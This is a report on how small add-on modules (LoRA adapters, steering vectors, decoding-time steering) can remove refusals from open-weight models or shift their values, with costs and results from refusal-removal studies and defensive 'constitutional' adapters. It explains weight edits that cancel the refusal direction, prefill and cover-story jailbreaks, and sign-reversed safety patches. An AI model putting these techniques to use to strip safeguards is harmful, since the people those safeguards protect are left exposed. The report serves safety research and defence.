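# Cheap Steering Modules and the Steering of Open AI Models Toward Harmful Values

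## What cheap steering modules are and what counts as a harmful value

A steering module is a small add-on that changes how a large language model behaves without changing the model's own weights, the numbers it learned in training. The module may be a file of extra weights, a list of numbers added to the model's internal state as it runs, or a correction to the probabilities it uses to pick each word. Companies use these modules to adapt a general model to a particular job, and some researchers build them to make models safer. The same methods, with different training data, can make a model comply with harmful requests or become malicious, deceptive or extremist.

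Most of the concern is about open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Users reach a closed model only through a website, an app or a programming interface (API), so its developer can screen queries and shut down accounts. An open model's developer can do neither when people run copies on their own computers. MIT Technology Review drew this contrast in an October 2026 article, summarised by *Media Monitor* (2026), and said that open models were only a few months behind the best closed ones.

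### What "frozen" means

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities, software picks a token, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. The model's weights determine how it computes the scores, and they are the same for every prompt. Activations are the intermediate numbers that each layer produces for a particular text.

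A model trained only on a large body of text will continue almost anything, including abuse. Developers therefore give it safety training, which uses examples and ratings of good answers to teach it to follow instructions and decline dangerous requests. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports results for Meta's Llama 2 on a test that prompts a model to continue hateful statements. The largest untuned version produced toxic text 67% of the time, and the version tuned for chat never did.

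Training software repeatedly calculates how to change each weight to reduce the model's error, then makes a small adjustment. It leaves frozen weights unchanged, so after someone trains a module on top of a frozen model, the model's file still contains everything it originally learned, including its safety training. Removing the module restores the original model exactly.

### The four families of module

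The commonest module is an adapter, a set of extra trained weights that people can store and share as a separate file, and the commonest adapter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced it at Microsoft. Much of a model consists of large grids of numbers, or matrices, that multiply the activations. Full fine-tuning may change every entry of such a matrix W. LoRA leaves W alone and learns the change to it as the product of two thin matrices:

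W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16,777,216 weights. At rank 8, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, and together they hold 65,536 weights, or 0.4% of the original. Their product is a 4,096 by 4,096 grid, so it can change every entry of W, but the changes can have only eight independent directions.

Adding up these counts over all the adapted matrices gives the total for a whole model. In *LoRA Without Regret*, Thinking Machines, an AI company that sells fine-tuning, calculates this total as 3 million weights for a rank-1 adapter on a model of 8 billion. Hu and colleagues cut the stored file for the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The memory needed for training fell much less, from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, because the frozen model must stay in memory during training. Storing and sharing an adapter therefore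 takes far less memory than training one, though training is not expensive either. Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* lists training at about $0.40 to $32 per million tokens, depending on the model. The price for a model of 4 billion weights is $0.74, so one pass over a corpus of 45 million tokens would cost about $33, excluding the cost of writing the corpus.

Thinking Machines found that LoRA, given a few correct settings, matches full fine-tuning on the amounts of data typical of this later stage of training. It fell behind only when the dataset exceeded the adapter's capacity. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing those results, puts LoRA's computation at about 67% of that for full fine-tuning.

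Two further properties of LoRA matter for misuse. First, a user can multiply the change BA by a number α, the steering strength. Zero switches the module off, two doubles the change in the weights, and a negative value reverses it, though whether the behaviour reverses as neatly has to be tested. Second, anyone who holds the weights can permanently add BA to W and save the result. Hu and colleagues recommend this because the merged model runs at full speed. Merging also means that the module is no longer a separate file, so the model that circulates afterwards looks like any other full model.

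Learned prompts are even smaller. A model converts an ordinary text prompt into vectors, one per token. A learned prompt consists of vectors found by training, which need not match any word. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, steered a model of 11 billion weights with a prompt five tokens long, or 20,480 stored numbers. On a set of language-understanding tasks, learned prompts matched full fine-tuning at that size and lagged behind it in smaller models. A prefix supplies such vectors at every layer, and Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, needed only 0.1% of the model's parameters. Training a learned prompt or a prefix requires the model's weights, since the training signal has to pass back through the frozen model. Hu and colleagues object that prefixes are hard to train and use up part of the length of text that the model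 can take in.

A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that software adds to the activations at some layer while the model writes, changing h to h + αv, where h is the activation, v the vector and α the steering strength. The usual method, *contrastive activation addition*, needs no training. As described in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), it uses many pairs of prompts that are identical except that one ends with an answer showing the wanted behaviour and the other with its opposite. The user runs the model on each pair, takes the difference between the activations at the answer, and averages these differences. This cancels what the prompts in each pair share and leaves a direction associated with the behaviour. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) lists several variants, including one that uses a single pair and one that works on selected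 attention heads (the parts of a layer that carry information between tokens). For a model whose activations are 4,096 numbers wide, a vector for one layer is 4,096 numbers, and computing it takes only the compute needed to run the model on the pairs. The user must be able to read and alter activations, which in practice means holding the weights or running the server.

Decoding-time steering leaves the inside of the large model alone and changes its next-word probabilities. Liu and colleagues take a small model in two versions, one tuned for the wanted behaviour and one untuned. At each step they add to the large model's score for every token the difference between the two small models' scores:

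new score = large model + small tuned model − small untuned model

Suppose the large model gives word X a score of 2 and word Y a score of 3, so Y is more probable. The tuned helper gives them 4 and 1, and the untuned helper gives them 2 and 2. Adding the tuned helper's scores to the large model's and subtracting the untuned helper's gives 4 for X and 2 for Y, which makes X about seven times as probable as Y. Using helpers with 7 billion weights, Liu and colleagues closed 88% of the gap between the untuned 70-billion-weight Llama 2 and its chat version, averaged over tests of knowledge, reasoning and safety.

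This is the bulkiest of the four, because two extra models must run beside the large one for every word. All three must also share a vocabulary. But the helpers can be much smaller than in that experiment. *CoSteer* (2025), which used the method as a baseline, paired a 32-billion-weight model with helpers of 0.6 billion weights. Tuning the helpers can also be quick. *DExperts* (2021), which introduced the method, reports a useful result from about three minutes of tuning on one graphics processor.

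### Who can attach a module

| Access | Modules it permits | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| The weights themselves | All four families | Nobody, once someone has downloaded them |
| A fine-tuning service | Adapters, from examples the customer supplies | The provider |
| Next-word probabilities | Decoding-time steering | The provider |
| Text in, text out | None of the four; ordinary written prompts only | The provider |

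Companies are restricting two kinds of access to closed models, fine-tuning and token probabilities, which are the two middle rows of the table. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company closed self-serve fine-tuning to new organisations on May 7, 2026, and will accept no new jobs from existing customers after January 6, 2027. In 2021 *DExperts* could steer a small GPT-3 model because OpenAI's API returned probabilities for the 100 most likely tokens at each step, and Liu and colleagues later used only the top 5 from GPT-3.5. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) queried 710 model endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access. Only 164 of them (23%) returned any probabilities, and none returned more than 20 per step. According to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Google stopped offering probabilities with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and Anthropic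 has never offered them for Claude. Open weights are becoming the main way for outsiders to steer a model, and they allow everything in the table.

### Refusal removal and value steering

A harmful value in a model is a disposition to recommend, endorse or pursue ends that hurt or mislead people. The terms "harmful", "unsafe" and "misaligned" cover at least four different outcomes, though studies of steering often treat them as one.

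Refusal removal makes a model answer requests that its safety training taught it to decline, but it doesn't necessarily change the model's outlook. The model may give the same sensible career advice as before, and the harm depends on a user making a harmful request.

Value steering changes what the model recommends, endorses or aims at, even when nobody asks for anything harmful. One form is a broadly malicious character, as in emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow set of bad examples makes the model misbehave on unrelated subjects. Another is deception, where the model tells the user something that conflicts with the information it has, or conceals what it is doing. A third is a political or extremist outlook, which shows in how the model frames a news event or whom it blames for a grievance. A political lean is not harmful in itself, and people will disagree about where harm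 begins. The clear cases are endorsing violence or the subjection of a group, and trying to persuade people without their knowledge.

Either outcome can occur without the other. A model with an extremist slant may still decline to explain how to build a weapon, so it could get a perfect score on a test that only counts refusals. A model without refusals may have no slant. The victims also differ, because a person who removes refusals usually knows what they are getting, while a person who chats with a value-steered model may not.

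There is also some evidence from inside the models that refusing a request and being able to write the harmful answer depend at least partly on separate mechanisms. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) deleted weights that harmful answers depended on. In safety-trained models, this reduced harmful output and increased refusals. In some of these models, including a Llama model, harmful output stayed lower even after the researchers disabled refusal, but in others it did not.

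### How researchers score the outcomes

The crudest score is a refusal count. Researchers send a model a list of harmful requests, and a script searches the replies for stock phrases of apology or refusal. Gibberish lacks these phrases, so it is counted as compliance. The keyword count in the weight-deletion study also included cautionary language, so a reply that complied but added a warning could be counted as a refusal.

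Attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers, usually as judged by another model. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), a study of refusal removal, gave the same set of non-refused replies to two automated judges. One classified 75.1% of them as harmful, the other 55.8%. Over all replies, including refusals, those figures imply attack success rates of about 51% and 38%. The judges differed even more on non-refused replies from the models' original versions, at 79.0% and 29.6%. Attack success rates from studies with different judges are therefore not comparable unless the gap between them is very large.

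A reply that every judge calls harmful may still be useless to the person who asked. *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (2026) calls fewer refusals "necessary but not sufficient for harmful capability", and separately tests what the altered models can do. Some judging methods are meant to account for usefulness. *Constitutional Adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026), a study of modules that make models safer, uses a rubric that counts a reply only if it is specific and convincing.

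There is no list of forbidden requests to check a model against when testing for a malicious character. Lowet and Kurzeja instead used an automated auditor, a model that converses with the one under test, and a judge that rates the transcripts for several kinds of misbehaviour on a scale of 1 to 10. In a separate test, they gave the model simulated email and the chance to leak embarrassing information, and recorded whether it did. They warn that such tests are harder to trust than tests of misuse, because models may recognise an evaluation and behave differently. Their results also show why misuse and malicious character need separate scores. Safety instructions in the prompt protected a model against several stock attacks about as well as the modules did, at least in short conversations, but had no significant effect on the misbehaviour ratings. The two are not independent, however, since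 pushing the model's activations along the refusal direction, which largely determines whether a model declines a request, improved both results.

Deception is harder to score than either, because a false statement may be a mistake. To call it a lie, a researcher needs evidence that the model had the right answer available, such as the model giving that answer when nothing is at stake. A judge who sees only one reply does not have that evidence.

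Researchers usually measure a model's opinions and outlook with a questionnaire. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) used multiple-choice sets on personality, dangerous behaviours, politics and ethics. It scored each item as the logit of the answer that shows the trait minus the logit of the answer that does not, and took the change in that score as the effect of steering. This measure is perhaps too sensitive. If the score moves from −3 to −1, the steering effect is +2, but the model still prefers the answer that does not show the trait. A preference between two letters also doesn't establish what the model would write in an essay or advise a user to do.

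### The kinds of evidence

Theory explains why a small change can have a large effect and why the same method can be used for opposite purposes. It shows what is possible but provides little evidence of how often anyone does it. Controlled experiments on models can establish cause, because the steered and unsteered versions differ only in the module. However, they cover particular models, prompts and judges, and many of the models are small or old. Only experiments on people can show whether a steered model changes anybody's mind, and a shift of opinion measured minutes after a conversation may not last.

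Public repositories show which models and adapters people share and how often others download them. Download counts do not measure use, however, and they omit merged or privately held modules. Case reports document actual misuse but do not show how typical it is. Some tests of defences measure tamper resistance, which is how well a safeguard survives when someone who holds the weights tries to remove it. Failing such a test proves that the particular safeguard can be defeated, but passing shows only that it withstood the attacks the testers tried, with the time and computing power they allowed.

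## Why the same module can add or remove safeguards: the theory

Whoever runs a steering module can multiply the change it makes by any number, including a negative one. The arithmetic is the same whether the change makes the model safer or more dangerous, so a module that strengthens a safeguard at one steering strength should weaken it at the negative of that strength. This is exactly true of each word choice in decoding-time steering. It is an approximation for adapters and steering vectors, and experiments so far only partly support it there.

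### One formula for most of the families

An adapter changes the weights W to W + αΔW, where ΔW is the product BA in a LoRA, and a steering vector changes the activation h to h + αv. Decoding-time steering has the same form if we also multiply its correction by α, which changes log p to log p + α(log p_tuned − log p_untuned) before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1.

Learned prompts fit less well, because they add extra vectors to the input and leave nothing obvious to multiply.

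*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes adapters and steering vectors with a single equation. A typical layer computes Wh + b, where h is the incoming activation and b is a fixed list of numbers called the bias. With both kinds of module attached, it computes (W + αΔW)h + (b + αv). The adapter adds αΔWh, which depends on h and so on the text the model is processing. The vector adds αv regardless of the text, which is equivalent to changing the bias. An adapter can therefore learn to treat requests for a recipe and for a weapon differently, while a plain vector shifts the layer's output by the same amount for both.

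*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) establishes a first-order equivalence between changing a model's weights and editing its activations, meaning the two are nearly interchangeable for small changes but may not be for large ones. Its method edits only activations and trains 0.04% as many parameters as full fine-tuning, yet it came within 0.2 to 0.9% of full fine-tuning's accuracy on a moderate set of tasks.

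The argument that reversing a module reverses its effect depends on the change being small. A change in an early layer passes through all the later layers, which are nonlinear, so its effect on behaviour is roughly aα + cα² plus smaller terms, where α is the module's strength. When α is small, the first term dominates, and reversing α reverses the effect. The second term keeps its sign because (−α)² = α², so at larger strengths a module and its reverse can both do damage. Decoding-time steering avoids this problem because it acts on the final scores, after all the layers.

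### A module as a reward

There is a deeper reason why the difference between a tuned and an untuned model can be scaled like this. Developers often finish a model's training by rewarding answers that people rated highly. If they did only that, the model could drift into odd text that happens to score well, so they also penalise it for moving away from its starting point. Let r(x, y) be the reward for answer y to prompt x, π₀ the starting model's probability for that answer, and π the probability after training. Training tries to maximise the average, over the model's own answers, of

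r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where β sets the weight of the penalty. To find the best possible π, define a candidate

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. Solving this for r and substituting it into the quantity above turns the average into β log Z(x) minus β times the average of log(π/π*). That last average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between π and π*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical. So the candidate is the optimum, and taking logarithms gives

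log[π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] = r(x, y)/β − log Z(x)

Z(x) is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when we compare two answers. Apart from this constant, the log-ratio between the trained model and its starting point is the reward divided by β.

In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) built a widely used training method on the optimum, which they credit to earlier work. The method learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. They also prove that, under mild assumptions, for any reward function there is a model whose log-ratio represents it, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. The theorem covers bad rewards as well as good ones. If the raters had preferred the other answer in every pair, the same method would have learned a reward with the opposite sign. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed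 as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives the same optimum as a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

Multiplying the log-ratio by α and adding it to the starting model's log-probabilities gives a model proportional to π₀ · exp(αr/β). At α = 2, this is the model that training would have produced with half the penalty, and at α = 0 it is the starting model. At α = −1, it is the optimum for the reward −r, which makes it the ideal model for someone whose preferences are the reverse of the raters'.

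Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, worked this out for defensive purposes. Developers normally retrain a model several times to find a good β, but the formula lets them try different values on a model they have already trained. The exact version would require a sum over every possible answer, so in practice they approximate it by applying the formula one token at a time. The method also runs two models side by side, which doubles time and memory, and *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (2025) explores putting the same control into a single model. In one illustration, a 7-billion-weight model complied with a request about credit card fraud at α = 0, warned against it at α = 1, and gave a warning that was losing coherence at α = 10.

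Someone who has both the starting model and the trained one can undo safety training by setting α = 0. They need a negative α only to make a model worse than the one the developer started from.

### A harmless example: tone of voice

Suppose a model is equally likely to choose a formal word, "purchase", or a casual one, "buy", and a module favours the formal word 4 to 1. In the formula, the ratio of tuned to untuned probability is then four times as large for "purchase" as for "buy". At strength α, the odds in favour of "purchase" are 4^α to 1.

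| Steering strength α | Odds of formal to casual | Probability of the formal word |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 16 to 1 | 94% |

At α = −1, the formal module acts as a casual one, although nobody trained a casual module. Over ten such choices, the text would average eight formal words at α = 1 and two at α = −1, a difference readers would notice.

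The strength needed also depends on the starting odds. If "purchase" was a million times less likely than "buy" in the starting model, the same module would need α = 10 to make the two about equally likely, because 4 to the tenth power is roughly a million. At strengths like that, text starts to become incoherent, so scaling a module works best on behaviour the starting model already produces fairly often.

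### Modules that defend

The fullest case for using this machinery defensively comes from Lowet and Kurzeja, whose September 2026 paper calls its modules constitutional adapters. They started from the document in which Anthropic sets out the values it wants its Claude models to have, known as Claude's constitution. From it a Claude model wrote about 18,000 documents, some of them conversations in which an assistant handles a difficult dilemma well and most of them stories about an AI character who behaves in line with the constitution. None contained a harmful request or an attack. The researchers trained a module on this corpus, and a second module on a control corpus of the same size and style, derived from a handbook on careful work that contained no ethics. Then they subtracted the second from the first:

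ΔW = (change learned from the constitution) − (change learned from the control)

The subtraction, which itself uses the negative sign, is meant to cancel what the two corpora share, such as format and style, and leave the values.

The module has two versions, both made for a model of about 4 billion weights. One is a LoRA with 426,000 weights, about 0.01% of the model. The other is a steering vector with 330,000 weights, whose strength at each token depends on the activation there. Both were trained on the base model, the version before it learned to chat, and then attached to the finished chat model without further training.

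The modules' advantage over safety prompts and refusal steering was largest against attackers who start with an innocent topic and escalate over several turns. Both versions raised the share of such attacks that failed by about 30 percentage points, over three times the gain from steering along the refusal direction. Without a defense, the model failed to resist 99% of one kind of multi-turn attack and 95% of another. The LoRA reduced these rates to about 75% and 59%, averaged over three training runs, so most of the attacks still succeeded. The gain against the first attack was 16 points in one run and 34 in another, although the runs differed only in random seed.

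The modules also raised refusals of harmless requests by 10 to 18 points, much as refusal steering did. Scores on knowledge and mathematics barely changed, but the LoRA reduced the share of programming tasks solved from 46% to 25%, a large loss for a general-purpose assistant. The variable-strength vector reduced it only to 38% and improved resistance to multi-turn attacks by a similar amount to the LoRA. Effects in three other model families were somewhat smaller and less consistent.

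A company that serves a model through an API can adjust the module's strength, α, as needed. Lowet and Kurzeja tried strengths from 0.5 to 1.25 and found a smooth trade-off between resisting attacks and answering harmless questions. They suggest that a provider could raise the strength for a suspicious session instead of having to end the conversation. In *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs*, Campbell, Abbas and colleagues (2026) built a separate adapter for each of six kinds of harm and another that chooses between them, so that an operator can add or drop one as needed. Neither method protects an open-weight model from the person running it, who can leave the adapter off. Lowet and Kurzeja say that their method is for a party that controls the servers, and they did not test attackers who can alter the module.

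The most important result for the theory is that the control adapters, which were trained on text with no values in it, weakened safety, though one would expect them to have no effect on it. The success rate of a stock jailbreak template rose from 56% on the undefended model to about 96% with the control LoRA attached. Models with the control adapters also refused fewer harmless requests. However, the control LoRA improved resistance to one attack, which rephrases the request in the past tense. The automated auditor's ratings for misbehaviour also stayed about the same or improved slightly, so the value-free text seems to have loosened the model's refusals without making its character worse.

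### A patch that its authors expect to work in reverse

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, take a more direct route. Many organisations download models that strangers have fine-tuned, and the fine-tuning may have eroded the original safety training. Han and Takahashi go back to the original chat model, run it on harmful and harmless prompts, and subtract the average activation for one set from the average for the other. This gives a direction v, of length 1, which they build into a small adapter:

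ΔW = v(vᵀW)

The expression vᵀW picks out the part of a layer's output that lies along v. Adding αΔW to W multiplies that part by 1 + α and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. A positive α therefore strengthens the safety signal and a negative α weakens it. In this case, explaining the effect of the sign requires no theory of rewards. Extracting the direction requires no training and takes one or two minutes on a single older graphics processor for a model of 1 to 2 billion weights. The same patch then fits any model descended from the same original.

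Eight public relatives of Meta's Llama 3.2 1B chat model scored on average 4.9 points lower on safety than the chat model, and the patch raised their average by 8.5 points. The patch recovered only about half of the loss in the average score across safety, resistance to cyber misuse, over-refusal and general ability, and it lowered that score for three of the eight models. At 27 billion weights, the patch raised safety by 5.6 points but lowered the score for avoiding needless refusals by 7.6. These figures are rough. Han and Takahashi took the majority verdict of three judge models, but all three agreed on only 22% of the items, and on the small models, scoring with a single judge could turn the safety gain into a loss.

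They warn that someone who obtains the patch could apply it "with inverted sign to reduce refusal", so they treat their directions as controlled artefacts and prefer a staged release. The warning is credible because it is based on the algebra and on earlier studies of refusal removal, from which they took the method. But withholding the file may not achieve much, since anyone who has the original chat model can compute a similar direction in minutes.

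### Why safety training is easy to disturb

There are several reasons to think that removing a safeguard is easier than adding one. The sign argument implies that the two should take about the same effort, because it treats them as the same change in opposite directions.

One explanation is that safety behaviour depends on a small share of the model's weights, as Wei and colleagues (2024) argued. Han and Takahashi's survey of earlier work describes safety training as brittle when people delete weights or make low-rank edits, the kind of change that a LoRA makes. If a safeguard has only a few independent directions, a low-rank module is enough to disturb it.

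Qi and colleagues (2024) found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply, and that later in the reply the tuned model's probabilities are close to the base model's. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, measured this in Llama models with harmful prompts. The divergence between the tuned and base versions was about 1.8 at the start of a reply and fell to about 0.5 further on. Attacks that supplied the first four tokens of a compliant reply succeeded 47.5% of the time. The researchers then lowered the scores of tokens that the base model preferred, in proportion to the difference between the two models, and the success rate fell to 0.2%. This correction is decoding-time steering with a positive α, applied to selected tokens.

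This helps explain how a small push can have a large effect. Suppose a model opens with a refusal 99 times out of 100. A module that multiplies the odds against refusing by 100 lowers the chance of a refusal to about 50%, and if the model starts to comply, the later tokens do little to bring the refusal back.

Bach and colleagues attribute the pattern to the training signal, which they say is stronger for early tokens than for later ones because early tokens influence everything that follows. They may be right, but a simpler explanation would also fit. Once a training example has begun with an apology, the rest of the refusal is easy to predict, so the model learns little from it. Training of this kind would rarely include examples of recovering from a bad start. The remedy might be a stronger signal for late tokens if Bach and colleagues are right, or more examples of recovery if the simpler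 explanation is.

A third explanation comes from Ji and colleagues, who argue that further training tends to return models to what they learned in pretraining, the long first stage on a very large body of text. Safety training comes late and uses far less data, so its effects are lost first. The weakening that Lowet and Kurzeja saw with value-free text looks like an example. But when they ran the control adapters in reverse, at α = −1, defence also weakened. If value-free text simply pulled the model back towards pretraining, reversing the adapters should have made it safer.

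The idea of a "safety basin", which appears in the same survey by Han and Takahashi, fits better. A safety-trained model sits in a limited region of possible weights, and a modest step out of that region in almost any direction makes it somewhat less safe. In the terms used earlier, the α² term is large and negative. The evidence is thin, since it comes mainly from one small model, and the adapters were trained on the base version rather than the chat model they were attached to. But if the idea holds more widely, an attacker doesn't need a reversed safety module, because many careless changes to the weights would also weaken safeguards. A defender would have to find one of the few directions that strengthen them.

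### Does reversal produce the opposite value?

Weakening a safeguard does not necessarily give a model coherent harmful values. Algebraically, α = −1 gives the optimum for −r, but r rarely measures only one value. Raters reward answers for being correct, relevant and readable as well as safe, and the negative sign reverses all of these preferences together.

Adding a third option to the tone example shows the problem. Suppose the starting model gives "purchase" and "buy" 49.5% each and a misspelling 1%. The module still makes "purchase" 4 times as likely relative to "buy", and it also makes the misspelling 20 times less likely relative to "buy". At α = 1, "purchase" gets 80% as before, and the misspelling nearly disappears. At α = −1, "purchase" drops to 15%, but the misspelling rises to 24%, so a user who wanted casual prose would also get a lot of bad spelling. In a vocabulary of many thousands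 of tokens, far more of the options are errors than casual alternatives.

Xu and colleagues found something similar when they varied the strength of adapters, vectors and direct weight changes in two models of 7 and 9 billion weights. They tested psychopathic answers to a questionnaire, power-seeking, and a set of neutral concepts. They measured the log-odds of an answer showing the trait against one showing its opposite, and the odds that the model gave a valid answer of either kind. Near α = 0, the log-odds for the trait changed linearly with α, as the formula predicts, but farther from zero they leveled off. The odds of a valid answer peaked close to α = 0 and fell in both directions. Reversal therefore works only within a limited range of α. Xu and colleagues suggest that a large push takes activations outside the region that the rest of the model learned to handle, and curves based on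 that idea fitted their measurements closely. They add that they have barely explored safety-critical content.

Lowet and Kurzeja found that the directions of their variable-strength vectors were orthogonal, or at right angles, to the refusal direction, so moving along one leaves a model's position along the other unchanged. Reversing a constitutional module is therefore a different operation from reversing the refusal direction, and it may not remove refusals, though it could still be harmful. Two unrelated directions in a space of 2,560 dimensions are almost always close to orthogonal, and the constitutional modules improved resistance to attacks despite being orthogonal to the refusal direction, presumably because later layers combine the two signals. The only modules that Lowet and Kurzeja report running at a negative strength are the controls. Only experiments can show whether a reversed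 constitutional adapter would make a model malicious, incoherent, or a little less careful.

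## Experiments on adapters that remove refusals

If the theory is right about how easy safety training is to disturb, anyone with a model's weights should be able to remove its refusals with a small trained change, a few examples and little money. Researchers began testing this in 2023, and the early results supported it so consistently that later work has moved on to harder questions, such as how competent the model is afterwards and whether it can do anything it couldn't do before.

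### The 2023 experiments

Meta's Llama 2 70B was the most capable open-weight model at its release, and Meta gave the chat version extensive safety training. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) undid most of that training with a LoRA. They used one graphics processor (GPU) and spent less than $200 on renting it and generating the training examples.

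The researchers assembled 783 harmful requests in seven categories of misuse. The original chat model refused 744 of them (95%), and the altered one refused 5 (0.6%). They counted refusals by keyword and had a person read every reply from the altered model to add any the count had missed. Another 103 requests concerned copyright, a subject absent from the training examples. With those included, the altered model refused only 1.9%, so the LoRA had loosened refusal in general and not only on the subjects in its training data. General ability did not decline, as the score on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, went from 62% to 63%.

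As one control, Lermen and colleagues tried a simple prompt trick on the untouched chat models, which then refused only 35 to 55% of the requests in an older test set. A user could therefore get answers to about half of the requests without any training. The adapter raised that to nearly all of them, with no trick needed. They counted refusals but did not grade how useful the answers were, so their figures measure how often the models complied, not how dangerous the answers were. They withheld the altered weights, the training data and the exact method.

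Two other papers from the same month tested how little data is needed to remove refusals. In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) used 100 harmful examples and one hour on a GPU. This worked on eight models from five organisations, and the models still answered ordinary questions well. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) used only ten examples to fine-tune a closed model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service for less than 20 cents. The model then complied with nearly any harmful instruction. Customers of such a service cannot see whether the provider has trained an adapter or the whole model.

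Screening customers' training examples did not close that route. *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* describes later work by Bowen and colleagues (2025), who hid a small share of harmful examples among harmless ones. The data passed OpenAI's moderation, and the resulting version of GPT-4o refused up to 95.8% less often on standard tests. OpenAI is now closing this route by withdrawing self-serve fine-tuning.

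Qi and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data weakened safety, though by less. Some people therefore weaken a model's refusals without meaning to.

LoRA can do more of this accidental damage than full fine-tuning, even though it changes much less of the model. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) compared the two methods on two LLaVA models, which take images as well as text, using the same training data, which happened to contain some harmful samples. The LoRA versions answered more harmful requests than the fully tuned ones, although the two kinds were about equally helpful. The difference went away when the researchers removed the harmful samples, which suggests that LoRA had learned more from them. Removing them restored only part of the original safety.

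### What removal costs

According to *Badllama 3* (2024), the computing time needed to remove a model's safety training fell from hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022 to tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. With standard methods, removal took 5 minutes and cost less than $0.50 for the Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, and took 45 minutes and cost less than $2.50 for the one with 70 billion. These costs cover only GPU rental, so the drop from the $200 that Lermen and colleagues spent is smaller than it looks.

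The size of the adapter in *Badllama 3* may matter more than the cost of training it. The adapter is less than 100 megabytes, and anyone can attach it to their own copy of the model. Once one person has trained and shared it, everyone else only has to download it, so the training cost matters mainly to the first attacker, and even a much higher cost would not protect a popular model for long.

Removing refusals from a current frontier-scale model costs more, but still not much. The best recent figures concern GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Zhipu AI (known abroad as Z.ai) released in August 2026. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, tested the model for Anthropic and found that simple techniques bypassed its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated scenarios.

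*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) describes Anthropic's tests of three quite different techniques, only one of which changes the weights. Each was run 50 times. A cover story about a security exercise worked 64% of the time. Supplying the start of the model's reasoning, as if it had already agreed, worked 92% of the time, as one would expect if safety training mostly affects the first few tokens. Editing the weights to remove refusal worked every time.

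None of the three was a trained adapter, but the weight edit could circulate as a very small adapter because its change to each matrix has rank 1. The edit cancels the refusal direction. In its usual form, it is the same operation as Han and Takahashi's safety patch at a strength of −1, which multiplies the safety signal by zero.

Anthropic's edit took about 2,200 GPU-hours, or roughly $4,400. Vonk reports that the company estimates an experienced team would need about 600 hours and $1,200. Much of the larger sum presumably went to trial and error. The edited model refused 2 to 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from over 90%, and did no worse on science questions. The perfect score in the simulated scenarios, 50 successes out of 50, is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%. Other people put modified versions of GLM-5.3 online within days of its release.

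The pattern resembles the one from 2023. A trick in the prompt removes half or two thirds of a model's refusals, and changing the weights removes the rest. The weight change also lasts, so an attacker doesn't have to find a new trick for each request.

### How far to trust the GLM-5.3 figures

Anthropic sells access to closed models, and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. Vonk points out that Anthropic bases safety on users not having access to the weights, which is also the argument for depending on its products.

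The weight-editing result is credible because groups with no stake in the matter have been getting similar results on other models for three years. Fasano and colleagues state that the same attacks did not succeed against Anthropic's safeguarded Claude models, but by Vonk's account Anthropic could try only the cover story on Claude. Its API does not let users write the start of the model's reasoning, and outsiders do not have the weights to edit. For the other two attacks, Anthropic's comparison shows only that access to Claude is restricted. Claude's refusals might disappear just as cheaply if someone obtained its weights.

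The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology, has made its own assessments. The results in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers the previous version of the model, look more favorable at first. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 clearly malicious requests, even when the testers added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

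Yet GLM-5.2 never refused on ten tasks that involved building a working exploit with no malicious purpose stated. Its safeguards responded to how a request was framed but did little about what the model was doing. CAISI did not test any version with the refusals removed, so it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. In its public summary, CAISI (2026) adds that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust, and the other assessor agrees.

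### Training against direct editing

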